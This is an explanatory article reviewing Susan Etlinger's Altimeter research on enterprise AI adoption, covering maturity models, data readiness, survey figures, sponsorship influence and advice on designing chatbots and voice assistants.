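# Susan Etlinger's Altimeter research on enterprise AI adoption and customer experience

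## What were the Altimeter reports, and how was the research done?

Susan Etlinger, a business technology researcher, wrote a series of reports between about 2016 and 2020 on how large companies were adopting artificial intelligence (AI). She wrote them at Altimeter, a San Francisco research and consulting firm that belongs to the consultancy Prophet. The reports cover the data and skills companies needed, the chatbots and voice assistants they were offering customers, and the ethical problems that could follow. An undated Microsoft profile lists her later post as Director AI and Innovation, responsible for research on the future of AI and for the business strategy behind Microsoft's own research efforts.

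Etlinger was an industry analyst at Altimeter. Industry analysts study a technology market and publish reports and advice for the companies that buy or sell in it. According to her staff biography at Prophet, she helped very large companies judge what AI could do for them and where it could go wrong, and helped technology vendors refine their product plans.

Etlinger wrote mainly for executives who had to decide whether to spend money on AI, most of whom were not engineers. The American Marketing Association's *Your AI's Ethical Lapses Could Be Causing CX Disasters* also introduced one of the reports to marketers ("CX" means customer experience), and Changelog, which publishes podcasts for software developers, hosted her in December 2018 to discuss another.

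### What she meant by AI

In *Ethical AI*, a short guide for executives, Etlinger (2019) defined AI as a set of technologies that let machines reproduce certain human abilities, such as seeing, speaking, reasoning, deciding and predicting. She ranked the ability to learn from past experience highest. Her definition describes what machines do without specifying how they do it.

She had reason to keep her definition of AI loose. In *Creating our Digital World with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an interview Adobe published after she moderated one of its events, she recalled asking computer scientists, statisticians, business people and others what AI is, and getting a different view each time. Her own wording also changed. In *Innovation + Trust* (2019), a slide talk, she picked out two attributes of AI, that it can act autonomously and that it can learn. By December 2020, in *Data and Artificial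 Intelligence* (2020), she was simply listing the technologies she meant: machine learning, computer vision, language technologies, robotics and deep learning. A loose definition does little harm in a report that gives advice, but it matters more when someone asks companies whether they "use AI", because a firm with one warehouse robot and a firm that prices every loan with a learned model can both answer yes.

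Machine learning means building software that derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. To catch card fraud, for example, a programmer could write a rule that blocks every foreign purchase above a certain sum. With machine learning, the programmer instead gives the software many past purchases, each labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and the software adjusts its calculation until its classifications match the labels as closely as they can. It may pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it depends on the future resembling the past. Etlinger pointed to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people abruptly changed what they bought and models trained on their old habits made mistakes.

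Customer experience covers all of a customer's dealings with a company, including its products, service and handling of complaints. AI can be a visible part of it, as when a customer types a question to a chatbot, or work behind the scenes, as when a model identifies which customers seem ready to buy or leave. Etlinger used the term more broadly than most marketers would, telling the American Marketing Association that "ethical AI and ethical data use are part of customer experience." That view explains why reports about business software give so much space to bias, privacy and trust.

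### The reports

The earliest report with a firm date is Altimeter's *The Age of AI*, an overview of business uses and risks that a library catalogue dates to 31 January 2017. Neither the catalogue nor Altimeter's summary page, which gives the title as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists an author. For *AI in the Enterprise*, Etlinger drew case studies from large companies and start-ups. Altimeter's page for that report has a 2019 copyright line but no publication date.

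Two Altimeter reports from 2017 focused more on customers. *The Conversational Business* covered conversational interfaces, which let people use a service by speaking or writing in ordinary language. *The Customer Experience of AI* set out principles for companies whose customers interact with machine-learning systems. *The AI Maturity Playbook*, published in December 2018, centres on a maturity model, a table of stages that an organisation can use to judge its progress in adopting a technology.

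After the March 2019 executive guide and a longer report on responsible AI, Etlinger returned to conversational technology. *The Conversational Brand* (Etlinger and Muñoz, 2020) covers digital assistants, Etlinger's term for both chatbots, which converse in text, and voice agents, which converse in speech. Darcy Muñoz led the naming and verbal branding practice at Prophet.

| Date | Report | Method | Funding |
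|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 or earlier | *AI in the Enterprise* | Interviews with executives and start-up founders; case studies | – |
| 31 January 2017 | *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (no author listed) | – | – |
| June 2017 | *The Conversational Business* | 24 interviews | – |
| 2017 | *The Customer Experience of AI* | Interviews with academics and with experts in data science, engineering, customer experience and design | – |
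| December 2018 | *The AI Maturity Playbook* | – | – |
| 14 March 2019 | *Ethical AI: A Quick-Start Guide for Executives* | Current and past Altimeter research, books, articles and news stories; contributions from people in the industry | Salesforce |
| 2019 | *Innovation + Trust* | – | – |
| By April 2020 | *Conversational Business 2020* | – | – |
| 8 April 2020 | *The Conversational Brand* (with Darcy Muñoz) | Altimeter research and Prophet's consulting experience | Altimeter and Prophet |
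| December 2020 | *Data and Artificial Intelligence* | Survey of 628 professionals | Altimeter |

A dash marks a detail that Altimeter's public listings leave out.

The research behind the ten reports overlaps. Etlinger and Muñoz mention in an endnote that much of their material on trustworthy design had already appeared in *Conversational Business 2020*, and Etlinger drew on earlier Altimeter work for the executive guide. This is normal for an analyst who keeps covering the same subject, but it means that advice repeated in two of the reports has not necessarily been confirmed independently.

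### What interviews can show

At least three of the reports are based on expert interviews. The analyst picks people who have built, bought or studied a technology, asks what they did and what went wrong, and looks for patterns in the answers. For *The Conversational Business*, Altimeter interviewed 24 "enterprise companies, technology innovators, and other experts" and used their answers to compile use cases, six rules for building a better bot and a guide to risks.

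Twenty-four interviews are a good way to find out which problems exist. If one company in ten has had a particular problem with its chatbot, and an analyst interviews 24 companies chosen at random, all of them candid, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Interviews also reveal the vocabulary and established practices of the people doing the work. A questionnaire is worse at this because its writer has to know most of the possible answers beforehand.

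The 24 interviews are nearly useless for estimating how common a problem is. If six of the 24 companies report a problem, the best estimate is that a quarter of all companies have it, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true shares that fit the result) runs from about 12% to 45%. The real uncertainty is greater, because this interval assumes a random sample, and Altimeter describes the people it interviewed as industry leaders. Companies that had tried a chatbot and dropped it were probably less likely to be interviewed. Some of the 24 companies also made the technology, so they had a stake in how promising it looked.

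The six rules are the considered opinion of people with early experience of chatbots. They were probably the best guidance anyone could offer in 2017, but interviews cannot establish that advice works, and nobody had yet checked the rules against results. Testing one would mean comparing bots that follow it with similar bots that do not, and measuring how many customers got their problem solved. There was not much to compare then. Altimeter itself found that organisations were still piloting chatbots "in some very focused ways".

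Before 2020, the reports often used figures from other firms. The summary of *The Conversational Business* opens with a forecast from Gartner, a much larger analyst firm, that virtual assistants would be "universally accepted" by 2019. The abstract of *The Age of AI* includes another Gartner forecast and a market-size estimate from the research firm Markets & Markets. In the executive guide, Etlinger cited a Gartner survey in which the number of chief information officers who "have deployed or plan to deploy" AI had tripled within a year. That figure combines plans with deployments, so it cannot show how many companies were using AI.

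Larger studies of the period combined surveys with interviews. In 2017, Gerbert, Reeves and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, working with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, surveyed more than 3,000 executives and conducted over 30 interviews. Etlinger's December 2020 report drew on Altimeter's own survey, which let her put percentages on her claims. Those percentages are based on what respondents reported about their own companies or their clients, and no one audited the answers.

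### Who paid for the research

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, sponsored the March 2019 executive guide. Altimeter disclosed this at the back of the guide, stating that Salesforce may have informed the research but that all findings and analysis are independent and represent Altimeter's body of research.

Four of the five quotations in the text come from executives at Salesforce, the sponsor: Paula Goldman, then Chief Ethical Use Officer, and Kathy Baxter, Ethical AI Architect. The fifth comes from Lily Jampol, a social scientist at the diversity consultancy ReadySet. The substance of the first two recommendations, to find a community of people already working on the problem and to listen before acting, comes from Goldman. The text ends with her prediction that the organisations that work hardest at keeping trust will win.

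None of this makes the advice wrong. Goldman and Baxter held two of the few jobs of their kind in 2019, and an analyst with no sponsor might well have called them first. Whether a company should check its data set for bias doesn't depend on who sponsors the guide. The guide's commercial argument, that trust will be key to growth, calls for more caution, because a software company that has just appointed a chief ethical use officer would like its customers to believe it. The claim may be true, but the guide offers no measurement to support it, and Etlinger concedes, a few lines before the closing quotation, that no generally accepted metrics for ethics programmes yet existed.

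Etlinger and Muñoz state that Altimeter and Prophet paid for all of *The Conversational Brand*, which the firms released free under a licence that lets others share it. Self-funding removes a sponsor's influence but not the publisher's own interest. Prophet sells brand strategy, and the briefing advises companies to involve brand strategists early in a chatbot project. One of its authors ran the firm's naming practice for clients, and the briefing discusses at length how to name a digital assistant. It also quotes two Prophet partners, links to an online assessment of the reader's own "conversational strategy", and closes with a page on how to hire the firm for consulting, workshops or continuing advice.

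Other Altimeter reports were similar. Readers filled out a form to get *The Customer Experience of AI*, and the same page offered Altimeter's help with designing "customer-centric experiences". The December 2020 survey report, also free and self-funded, ends with a similar list of services. Such research is partly advertising, as its readers presumably knew.

This probably biases which questions get asked and how urgent the answers sound. A consulting firm has little to gain from a report concluding that most companies can safely ignore chatbots for five years. Gloomy findings can be biased too, because a company that learns it is behind its rivals or that its data is disorganized is more likely to hire a consultant than one that learns it is doing fine. An unwelcome result therefore doesn't by itself show that the research was independent.

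Sponsorship is also a poor guide to which companies a report presents favourably. In the December 2020 report, which Altimeter paid for itself, Etlinger named Microsoft and Salesforce as examples of global businesses that had begun to treat responsible technology as a business imperative. One had sponsored her guide the year before, and the other later employed her. She may have named them because she thought they were ahead, and many people in the field would have agreed. But her job included advising vendors, so a reader who wanted to rely on her judgement would need to look at what the two companies had done.

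## What did she find was holding companies back?

Many of the companies Etlinger interviewed for *The AI Maturity Playbook* had already hired data scientists who could build models, but they struggled to turn those models into products the whole organisation could use. Etlinger told the Changelog podcast Practical AI that this challenge was partly technical but also involved culture and recruiting, and that she hadn't expected it to come up so often.

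### Four shifts

The Playbook starts from four changes in how companies work. People interact with computers less through screens and more through speech, images and other sensory input. Decisions move from business rules to probabilities. Data analytics, which reports on past events, gives way to data engineering, which builds data into products during development. And leaders rely less on rank and expertise and more on data. By 2019 Etlinger had added a fifth change to her slides, from the "wild west" to responsible AI.

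Etlinger thought the biggest obstacle was the move from rules to probabilities, which her slides illustrate with a credit card example. Under the rule, the bank freezes any card used outside the United States without a travel plan on file. The model estimates a 92% chance that the same transaction is valid, and the bank authorises it.

Of 1,000 transactions like that one, about 920 are legitimate and 80 are fraudulent. Freezing them all stops the fraud but also blocks the honest customers, while approving them all lets the fraud through.

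Whether the bank should approve or block depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a fraud costs the bank L dollars, and wrongly blocking a customer costs C dollars, including the phone call and the chance that the customer switches to another card. Approving one of these transactions costs 0.08 × L on average and blocking it costs 0.92 × C, so the bank should approve whenever L is less than 11.5 × C. If C is $20, the cut-off is $230. The bank should approve a $100 dinner, and either block a $2,000 watch purchase or text the customer to ask about it.

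Etlinger said on the podcast that a confidence level of 85% or 87% might be fine in one industry and "completely off the table" in another. The arithmetic shows why the acceptable level varies and why the shift is hard on an organisation. Somebody now has to choose a number, and a company that has always worked by rules has probably never written down what it costs to turn away an honest customer.

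### The maturity model

The Playbook's model has five pillars (strategy, data science, product and service development, organisation and culture, ethics and governance) and four phases (exploring, experimenting, formalizing, integrating). On the podcast, Etlinger described where each pillar starts and ends. Her later 2020 survey asked companies about three of the pillars, with answers that progress in similar steps. The table uses the survey's wording for strategy, data science and ethics. The other two rows come from the podcast, which gives only the start and end of each pillar.

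| Pillar | Exploring | Experimenting | Formalizing | Integrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Interest in AI, but no defined objectives or budget | Separate trials aimed at cutting costs or raising productivity | Leaders see AI as integral to the company's digital plans | AI delivers results across the business |
| Data science | Siloed data; analysis looks backwards | Data science has a leader; analysis starts to predict | A core skill in some groups | Continuous, compounding value from data |
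| Product and service development | Reacts to what has happened | – | – | Anticipates what will happen |
| Organisation and culture | Hierarchical | – | – | Dynamic, and willing to fail and learn quickly |
| Ethics and governance | No AI policy yet, but a plan for one | Company begins adding ethical principles to existing policies | Principles in use across the business | Principles built into contracts, product development and data use |

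A hypothetical bank whose board has made AI part of its three-year plan would be at the formalizing stage on strategy. It has a head of data science and a decent model for predicting card fraud, but its data scientists can't reach the system that holds its mortgage records, so it is at the experimenting stage on data science. It is still exploring on three other pillars, because its product managers wait for complaints before they change anything, its branches need head office's permission for the smallest trial, and it has yet to write its planned AI policy.

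Reading along the rows gives the bank five next steps, but a table of this kind can't rank them. The bank's weakest pillars aren't necessarily what is holding it back. Perhaps the fraud model disappoints because the call centre takes two days to unfreeze a card. Etlinger herself called the Playbook "a playbook for a playbook", meant to help people think through the issues. Her 2018 interview with Adobe is more useful here. She advised companies to start where they have a lot of data and a big problem to solve, which for this bank means card fraud. The bank could then write a policy on frozen cards before attempting one for all its uses of AI.

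### Data, skills and governance

Etlinger found that many companies were still using data to report on the past. Departments didn't share their data, and it was often not clean or labelled, so a model that worked for one team had no usable data to run on in other departments.

Companies that fix this may gain a data advantage that compounds. A bank that catches more fraud collects more confirmed cases, which its data scientists can use to retrain the model. With a better model, the bank annoys fewer customers, so more of them use the card and it sees more transactions. A rival that starts three years later has to catch up while the bank keeps improving. The advantage is limited, though, because halving the errors that come from having too few examples takes roughly four times as much data, and old examples lose value as criminals change their methods.

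The skills problem discussed on the podcast was more a mismatch than a shortage. Companies were hiring heavily from universities, where, Etlinger noted, people work to very different expectations. Chris Benson, a co-host of the podcast whom she had interviewed for the Playbook, had built an AI team at a previous employer. He was surprised to find that experienced programmers who had retrained in data science were better at applying their models than colleagues who had studied only data science, because the programmers already knew how to put a product into use.

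Etlinger's 2019 slides describe "few to no" governance structures for making sure that AI products reflect a company's values. In 2020 she wrote that companies generally start with principles and only then work out processes such as impact assessments. Her slides also recommend ethics incentives, but even the top answer on ethics in her survey doesn't include them, so a company could qualify for that answer while still paying its managers purely on sales.

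### The 2020 survey

Etlinger's December 2020 report drew on a survey of 628 executives and digital strategists, some of them at agencies or consulting firms. They came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, China and Southeast Asia. Altimeter set quotas for five industries: banking and finance, consumer products, healthcare, retail and technology. All the questions were multiple choice.

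| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reliance on data and AI during the pandemic | 25% a lot more; 41% a little more; 25% the same; 7% a little less; 2% much less |
| Customer data | 28% clean, shared and used strategically; 36% clean and shared; 26% clean but siloed; 9% not ready, with a plan; 2% not ready |
| Support for data science | 19% compounding value; 30% a core skill in some groups; 30% a leader in place and moving to prediction; 20% siloed data; 2% no capacity |
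| Role of AI in strategy | 18% part of the company's fabric; 34% becoming critical; 25% separate trials; 19% exploring without a budget; 4% no use or plans |
| Spread of AI | 21% every department; 22% almost every department; 25% one department for years; 25% testing in one department; 8% none |
| Responsible AI | 24% built into policies and processes; 57% principles introduced or rolled out; 14% only a plan; 6% nothing beyond the law |
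| Conversational technologies for customers | 42% across the business; 33% for some uses; 19% planning; 5% none |
| Objectives for digital assistants | 19% core to the business; 37% clear about the potential; 26% "nice-to-have"; 15% little support; 3% no objectives |
| Digital assistants and the brand | 18% fully aligned; 81% somewhere in between; 2% separate, with no plans to align them |

Rounding makes some rows add up to 99% or 101%.

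The survey fits what Etlinger had heard about scaling AI. Of the respondents, 92% said their organisation used AI, but half said it was confined to one department, and half of those departments were still testing it. Companies had also adopted digital assistants faster than they had worked out what to do with them, as 75% used conversational technologies but only 56% said they clearly understood the potential. Customer service was the most common use of assistants, at 58%, followed by sales and marketing (48%), employee productivity (47%), commerce (45%), business operations (36%) and recruiting (35%). Personal finance, health, transport and smart homes each drew between 23% and 32%.

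Almost two-thirds of survey respondents said that clean, labelled customer data was available across their business, which is hard to reconcile with the interviews. Perhaps large companies had improved in two years, but it seems more likely that executives and agency strategists, asked to choose from five statements, picked one that was too favourable. Etlinger's commentary is also too favourable in places. She wrote that banking and consumer products were the only industries where a majority used shared data strategically, but the shares she gave were 40% and 36%.

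Respondents seem to have read "using AI" loosely. When Altimeter asked about strategy, 23% said they had no plans for AI or were exploring it without a budget. When it asked about departments, only 8% said they didn't use AI. So at least 15% of the sample must have counted as non-users, or nearly so, in the first answer and as users in the second.

The survey hardly tests the skills finding, because Altimeter didn't ask whether companies could hire the people they needed. Companies with more than 50,000 employees, the largest group, were more likely to report continuing value from data. Etlinger presumed that they could afford the best graduates, but having more data and bigger budgets could also explain the result. Data science was, or was becoming, a core skill at 64% of companies that reach consumers through other businesses, compared with 43% of those that sell to consumers directly.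 The gap was similar for AI as a critical part of strategy, at 66% to 42%.

On governance, 81% said they had at least begun to introduce ethical principles, a better result than in 2018. Far fewer had built responsible practices into the whole business, and the share varied widely by region: 35% in Southeast Asia, 20% in Europe, 19% in North America and 13% in China. Etlinger attributed this variation mainly to government structures, rates of adoption and culture. The same pattern could appear if people in some regions were more willing than others to describe their employer as responsible.

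### How many companies were using AI?

Etlinger's 2019 slides repeat the Gartner claim from her executive guide that AI adoption had tripled in a year, and add that an estimated 37% of organisations now used it. The two figures measure different things. The 37% comes from a survey of more than 3,000 chief information officers that Gartner (2019) announced that January, and includes organisations that had deployed AI "or would do so shortly". A few months later, the Gartner analyst Elliot (2019) separated deployment from short-term plans in *Key Trends in Applying Real-World AI*, the slides for a talk in Georgia.

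| | 2018 survey | 2019 survey | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already deployed | 4% | 14% | 3.5 times |
| Short-term plans | 21% | 23% | 1.1 times |
| Both together | 25% | 37% | 1.5 times |

The tripling comes from the first row and the 37% from the last. Only 14% of organisations were using AI in 2019, and most of the 37% were still planning to. Gartner made the mistake first, writing in its own press release that deployment had "tripled" from 25% to 37%. A reader who compared the 37% with the 4% of chief information officers who had implemented AI in Gartner (2018) would conclude that adoption had grown ninefold in a year.

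The choice of respondents also matters. In December 2018 Gartner surveyed 106 members of its research panel, who had to be knowledgeable about the subject, and reported that 59% had deployed AI (Gartner, 2019). Two years later, when Altimeter found 92% using AI in some capacity, Gartner (2020) found 21% with projects in production and 79% exploring or piloting AI. The results of the two later surveys are closer than they look because Altimeter counted a test in one department as use.

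### What later studies found

The finding about data has held up best. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations, all of which had delivered measurable value. Only 6% had data that was fully ready for AI. Among those whose systems the researchers could assess, 59% had data scattered across several systems run by different teams. If even successful deployments had these problems, the 64% of Altimeter's survey respondents who reported clean data across the business seem optimistic.

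Messy data did not stop these projects, however. Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, could process the scanned documents, call transcripts and old code that earlier software couldn't handle, and in 88% of cases they made previously inaccessible data usable. Companies that connected their scattered systems did as well as those that had moved everything into one place. Etlinger's advice to break down data silos was sensible in 2020, but a company that followed it literally today might spend years building a central data store it doesn't need.

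Pereira and colleagues also asked what had been hardest to fix, and 77% of the answers concerned change management, data quality or process redesign. One logistics company received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone. Before any model could help, staff had to cut 750 invoice templates, most of them repetitive, to a few hundred. Experts then had to check thousands of the system's outputs and explain its mistakes. The system went live in eight weeks with 85% accuracy, and the work needed two people instead of seven. These findings support Etlinger's decision to treat organisation and culture as a separate pillar. In the seven cases that changed a whole organisation, executives had tied bonuses to the adoption of AI, but the study found no incentives for ethics.

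All 51 cases are successes, which limits what they can show about obstacles. Data was scattered in 59% of them, but that figure means little without the rate among failed projects. If 59% of the failures also had scattered data, it made no difference, but if 95% did, it was a serious handicap. The researchers acknowledge this bias, but it is easy to forget when they later report that security requirements never killed a project in the sample, since any project killed that way would not have been included.

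Evidence of a shortage of AI specialists is weaker. Gartner reported in January 2019 that 54% of respondents saw skills as their biggest challenge, but the figure came from an online survey of 83 people in April 2017. By 2020 Gartner was calling the lack of AI talent a myth and blaming companies' failure to connect AI to business value. In a survey by Gartner (2022), 72% of executives said they had or could get the AI talent they needed. One executive in the Stanford study still named people as the company's "number one issue". The company lacked people who understood both AI and the business process, which is close to what Benson had noticed in 2018.

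### Does maturity pay?

A maturity model implies that advancing to later stages is worth the money. In *Building Enterprise AI Maturity*, Weill, Woerner and Sebastian (2024) tested their own four-stage model on 721 companies surveyed in October 2022. Woerner repeated the test with 152 companies in 2025 in *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact*. The figures are percentage points above or below the industry average.

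| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies, 2022 | 28% | 34% | 31% | 7% |
| Growth, 2022 | −12.6 | −3.5 | +11.3 | +17.1 |
| Profit, 2022 | −9.6 | −2.2 | +8.7 | +10.4 |
| Share of companies, 2025 | 13% | 23% | 46% | 18% |
| Growth, 2025 | −26.5 | −6.8 | +4.7 | +13.9 |
| Profit, 2025 | −15.1 | −1.4 | +0.8 | +9.9 |

More mature companies did better in both surveys. In 2022, the greatest financial gain came between stages 2 and 3, when a company goes from pilots to using AI at scale. The 2025 briefing says this is where the greatest gain comes, but in the 2025 figures profit rises by 13.7 points between stages 1 and 2 and by only 2.2 between stages 2 and 3. Stage 1 contained about 20 companies by then, so a few companies having a bad year could account for much of the gap between stages 1 and 2.

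The way the researchers sorted companies is a bigger problem. They assigned each company a stage by asking how effective AI had been at improving operations, customer experience and dealings with business partners, not by checking which capabilities the company had. "Maturity" therefore already means that AI is working well in the respondent's opinion, and an executive whose company is having a good year will probably give a higher score.

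Even with a better measure, profits could be what leads to AI maturity, since profitable companies have money to spend on AI. Good management could also produce both the profits and the tidy data. Two surveys at different times can't separate these explanations unless they follow the same companies and show that maturity rose before profits did.

Gartner (2025) drew a similar conclusion from 432 respondents. It found that 45% of organisations with high AI maturity keep their AI projects running for at least three years, and concluded that good project selection, governance and engineering ensure that they last. Some of the link between maturity and long-lived projects follows from how Gartner defines maturity, because its lowest level is "planning/beginning" and a company that began last year cannot have a three-year-old project.

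Comparing a company with its own past avoids part of this problem. A translation company in the Stanford study had failed in its first attempt to use AI for recruiting because it ignored bias in the screening and expected the software to repair a broken process. On the second attempt, the chief executive took charge, the team mapped and fixed the process first, and they had a working system in about a month. Recruiters' time per role fell from three hours to three minutes. The company's size and industry can't explain the difference, since it was the same company with the same goal. But it had changed several things at once, and the models it could buy may well have improved between attempts.

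## What did she advise about chatbots and voice assistants?

Many companies in Altimeter's 2020 survey had digital assistants but no clear idea of what they wanted from them. Etlinger had been advising on that question since June 2017, when Altimeter published *The Conversational Business*.

### The case for conversation

A web form or phone menu makes the customer adapt to the company. Someone whose payment has bounced must guess whether the bank files the problem under "accounts", "payments" or "other", then supply the details in the form's order. In a conversation, the customer describes the problem in ordinary words and the software works out where it belongs. Altimeter called this a shift from commands to conversations. It expected companies to cut operating costs and find new revenue, and urged them to become "a trusted, indispensable ally to customers".

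Despite these large claims, the technology mostly worked badly. Facebook had opened its Messenger app to companies' chatbots in April 2016, to great publicity. Etlinger discussed the results on a podcast in 2017, and the sales-training firm Vengreso wrote in its summary that the bots "turned out to be pretty awful". PwC's *Chatbots and the five rules of conversational experience* offers the explanation that most conversational services were hard to use and couldn't do much.

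Etlinger still thought companies should experiment. She told Adobe in 2018 that AI had reached roughly the stage of the internet in 1993, and that the websites of the mid-1990s were awful too. The comparison explains how a technology can be both bad and important, but it isn't evidence that chatbots would improve, because many awful products from the 1990s disappeared.

A chatbot's success depended heavily on the task it was given. The Vengreso summary names Domino's and Taco Bell as companies whose bots gave customers a good experience. Both bots take orders from a fixed menu, so the software needs only a few details and can check each one against a list. Etlinger also wanted company cultures to treat what they learn from a failed pilot as a worthwhile result, because nobody knows how an AI product will perform until customers use it. *Executive Briefing* (Etlinger, 2018), a New York conference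 talk drawn from the report, focused on chatbots in financial services and media.

Altimeter's public summary doesn't list the report's six rules for building a better bot. O'Reilly's *6 practical guidelines for implementing conversational AI* quotes the same Gartner forecast as the report and is an example of good advice from the time, but it doesn't present its guidelines as Altimeter's rules. It recommends starting with a narrow task and a clear set of answers, then choosing between speech, typing, buttons and picture cards to suit the task. A driver may want to talk, for example, but few people want to hear their bank balance read aloud. The other guidelines cover the customer's situation, longer exchanges, emotion and branding.

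Longer exchanges were the hardest part. Designers of a typical chatbot listed the things a customer might want, called intents, and wrote sample phrasings for each. The software matched a message to the nearest intent, asked for any missing details and returned a prewritten answer. O'Reilly shows how quickly this gets complicated with an example from Kasisto, maker of the banking chatbot Kai. A customer asks Kai to pay Emily $5, and Kai finds two Emilys in her contacts. Before the payment goes through, she asks how much is in her checking account. Kai has to recognise her one-word reply, "Neubig", as the surname of the right Emily, treat the question about the balance as a new request, answer it, and return to the payment.

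Errors also compound over a conversation. If a bot interprets each message correctly 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the exchange, a five-message conversation succeeds 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. A narrow task helps by shortening the conversation and giving the bot fewer intents to confuse.

### Designing an assistant

Altimeter followed the 2017 report with *Conversational Business 2020*, which covers six trends behind the adoption of conversational interfaces and advises companies on planning and evaluating projects. *The Conversational Brand*, from April 2020, is about design. Etlinger and Muñoz start with the objective, which might be to attract more digitally savvy customers, reduce service calls, inform employees, free staff for harder work or sell more services.

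The choice of objective affects what counts as success. Suppose 1,000 customers take a problem to a bot, which solves 700 and passes the other 300 customers to a person. Calls fall by 70%. If the company then hides the button for reaching a person, perhaps 100 of those 300 customers give up, and the reduction in calls grows to 80%. The bot looks better if the target is fewer calls, but it still solves only 700 problems. A company that aims to reduce calls therefore needs to count solved problems as well.

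Next, the company should bring together the people who will build the assistant. According to Etlinger and Muñoz, the most common pitfalls arise when product, customer experience, design and brand teams work separately, which leads to overspending, design problems and a growing list of features. Subject-matter experts also have to join early, because they know where the answers are and how much rewriting they need before an assistant can use them. Many companies begin with password resets, appointments and common questions.

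The company then decides how closely to tie the assistant to its main brand. Google Assistant and Samsung Bixby carry their makers' names because they work across many products. For a trial that might go wrong, a name less connected to the main brand may be better. That protects the company only to a degree, since a customer who uses a bad assistant in her bank's app will blame the bank whatever the assistant is called.

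Etlinger and Muñoz turn to the assistant's identity only after this. It can be abstract, made of sound, colour and movement, or take the form of a person, robot or cartoon character. If it has a name like "Jim" or "Mark", customers know that they can ask for help but may think they are talking to a person, so the company has to tell them otherwise at the start. A name like "Woebot" makes it clear that the assistant is a machine, but users may not know how to engage with it. As a compromise, Etlinger and Muñoz suggest a name with human qualities that few people have, such as Siri, Cortana or Eno.

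That compromise is sensible, but Etlinger and Muñoz don't test it. Apple and Microsoft spent heavily on teaching people what Siri and Cortana were for, so the names may have contributed little to people's understanding. A voice assistant's name also has to sound unlike common words, or the device will wake up by mistake. "Anna" sounds too much like "and", and "Kai" too much like "bye". Kasisto's Kai avoids this problem in typed chat, which doesn't need a wake word.

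A chatbot's gender is harder to choose. Etlinger and Muñoz report that market research sometimes shows a preference for female chatbots in support roles. A company can ignore that research, or follow it and risk reinforcing a stereotype. Even if the chatbot has a neutral name such as Sam, users will ask about its gender. Names also suggest an age. In the United States, Jessica sounds like a child of the 1990s and Barbara like one of the 1950s. Etlinger and Muñoz leave these choices to the company and recommend that a diverse team make them.

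Etlinger advised using personality sparingly. Replies should be short, but not so clipped that customers worry about what the software is doing. Jokes in a first reply, or while a customer is trying to fix a problem, are likely to worsen frustration. Slang that suits a savings app for people in their twenties would sound absurd from a Wall Street broker.

The last rule is that the assistant should fail gracefully. It should make clear what it can do, and usually hand the customer to a person when it can't help. Etlinger and Muñoz spend one short paragraph on this and several pages on identity, which may be the wrong balance. The research firm Forrester surveyed consumers three years later, and its *People Avoid Chatbots* lists the most common complaints as bots not understanding the request, taking too long, being unable to help or making people start again, none of which concerns a bot's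 name or colour.

### A lost bank card

Etlinger used the lost card as an example in her interview with Adobe and in the 2020 briefing. The table applies her advice to a hypothetical bank.

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | A cheerful greeting, a joke and a long apology | One sentence of reassurance, then an offer to block the card |
| Confirmation | "Got it. Cancelling now." | The assistant gives the card's last four digits and asks whether to cancel it |
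| Escalation | The customer mentions a strange charge, and the bot repeats that it doesn't understand | The assistant transfers her to the fraud team, along with everything she has said so far |

Asking the customer to confirm may give a thief more time to spend. To reduce this risk, the assistant should freeze the card as soon as it knows which one she means, and ask before cancelling it. She can undo a freeze in a minute, but a cancellation may leave her without a card for a week. Etlinger and Muñoz don't make this distinction, but it fits their reasoning. They recommend extra confirmation because people get anxious when software takes an important step for them.

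Etlinger also distinguished between explicit and implicit intent. In the interview with Adobe, she gave the example of a customer whose explicit intent is to transfer money and whose implicit intent is to stay out of financial trouble. The customer with the lost card has asked to block it, but she probably also needs a way to pay for things tomorrow. A good assistant would order the replacement and offer a temporary card on her phone. In 2020 a designer had to foresee that need and write it into the script.

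### The forecast for 2019

The 2017 report quoted Gartner's forecast that virtual assistants would be universally accepted by 2019. Microsoft's *2019 voice report* (2019) found that 72% of respondents had used a digital assistant in the previous six months. But that figure includes people who had used one only once, and Microsoft described adoption as still in its early stages.

Mitchell (2022), in *The Dos and Don’ts of Conversational AI*, cites Forrester research from early 2019 in which 54% of US online consumers expected chatbots to make their lives worse. The article is a sponsored post promoting newer software, so Mitchell had a reason to pick an unflattering figure for older chatbots. Even so, Gartner seems to have been right that many people would try assistants but wrong that everyone would accept them.

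The forecast was also weak support for the report's argument because it was about personal assistants such as Siri, while most of Etlinger's readers were considering a chatbot for their own customers. People who set a timer by voice don't necessarily want to discuss a refund that way. In 2023, Forrester found that 71% of professionals familiar with the technology said their organisations had invested in chatbots, but only 16% of US online adults often used them to get help from companies.

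### What language models changed

Large language models removed much of the difficulty that had shaped the early advice. A model can read the whole conversation each time it replies, so it can easily match the answer "Neubig" to the question about which Emily. A 2025 handbook from the technical publisher Manning describes language models as an addition to the older methods that helps a system recognise what customers want, word its replies better and answer questions from documents it looks up. The handbook also calls for safeguards, because models can be biased or make things up.

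Some of the older advice therefore matters less. Designers no longer need to collect dozens of ways to say "I lost my card" or write every reply in advance. The reason for giving a bot a narrow task has also changed. In 2017 it was that bots could interpret so little of what people said. Today a bank might let its assistant discuss almost anything about an account but strictly limit which payments it can make, because a mistaken payment costs money.

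Failing gracefully has become harder. A scripted bot could be set to transfer the customer to a person whenever a message matched none of its intents, but a language model can nearly always produce a plausible reply, even confidently describing a refund policy that the bank doesn't have. The bank now has to check answers against its policies and decide in advance which subjects always go to a person.

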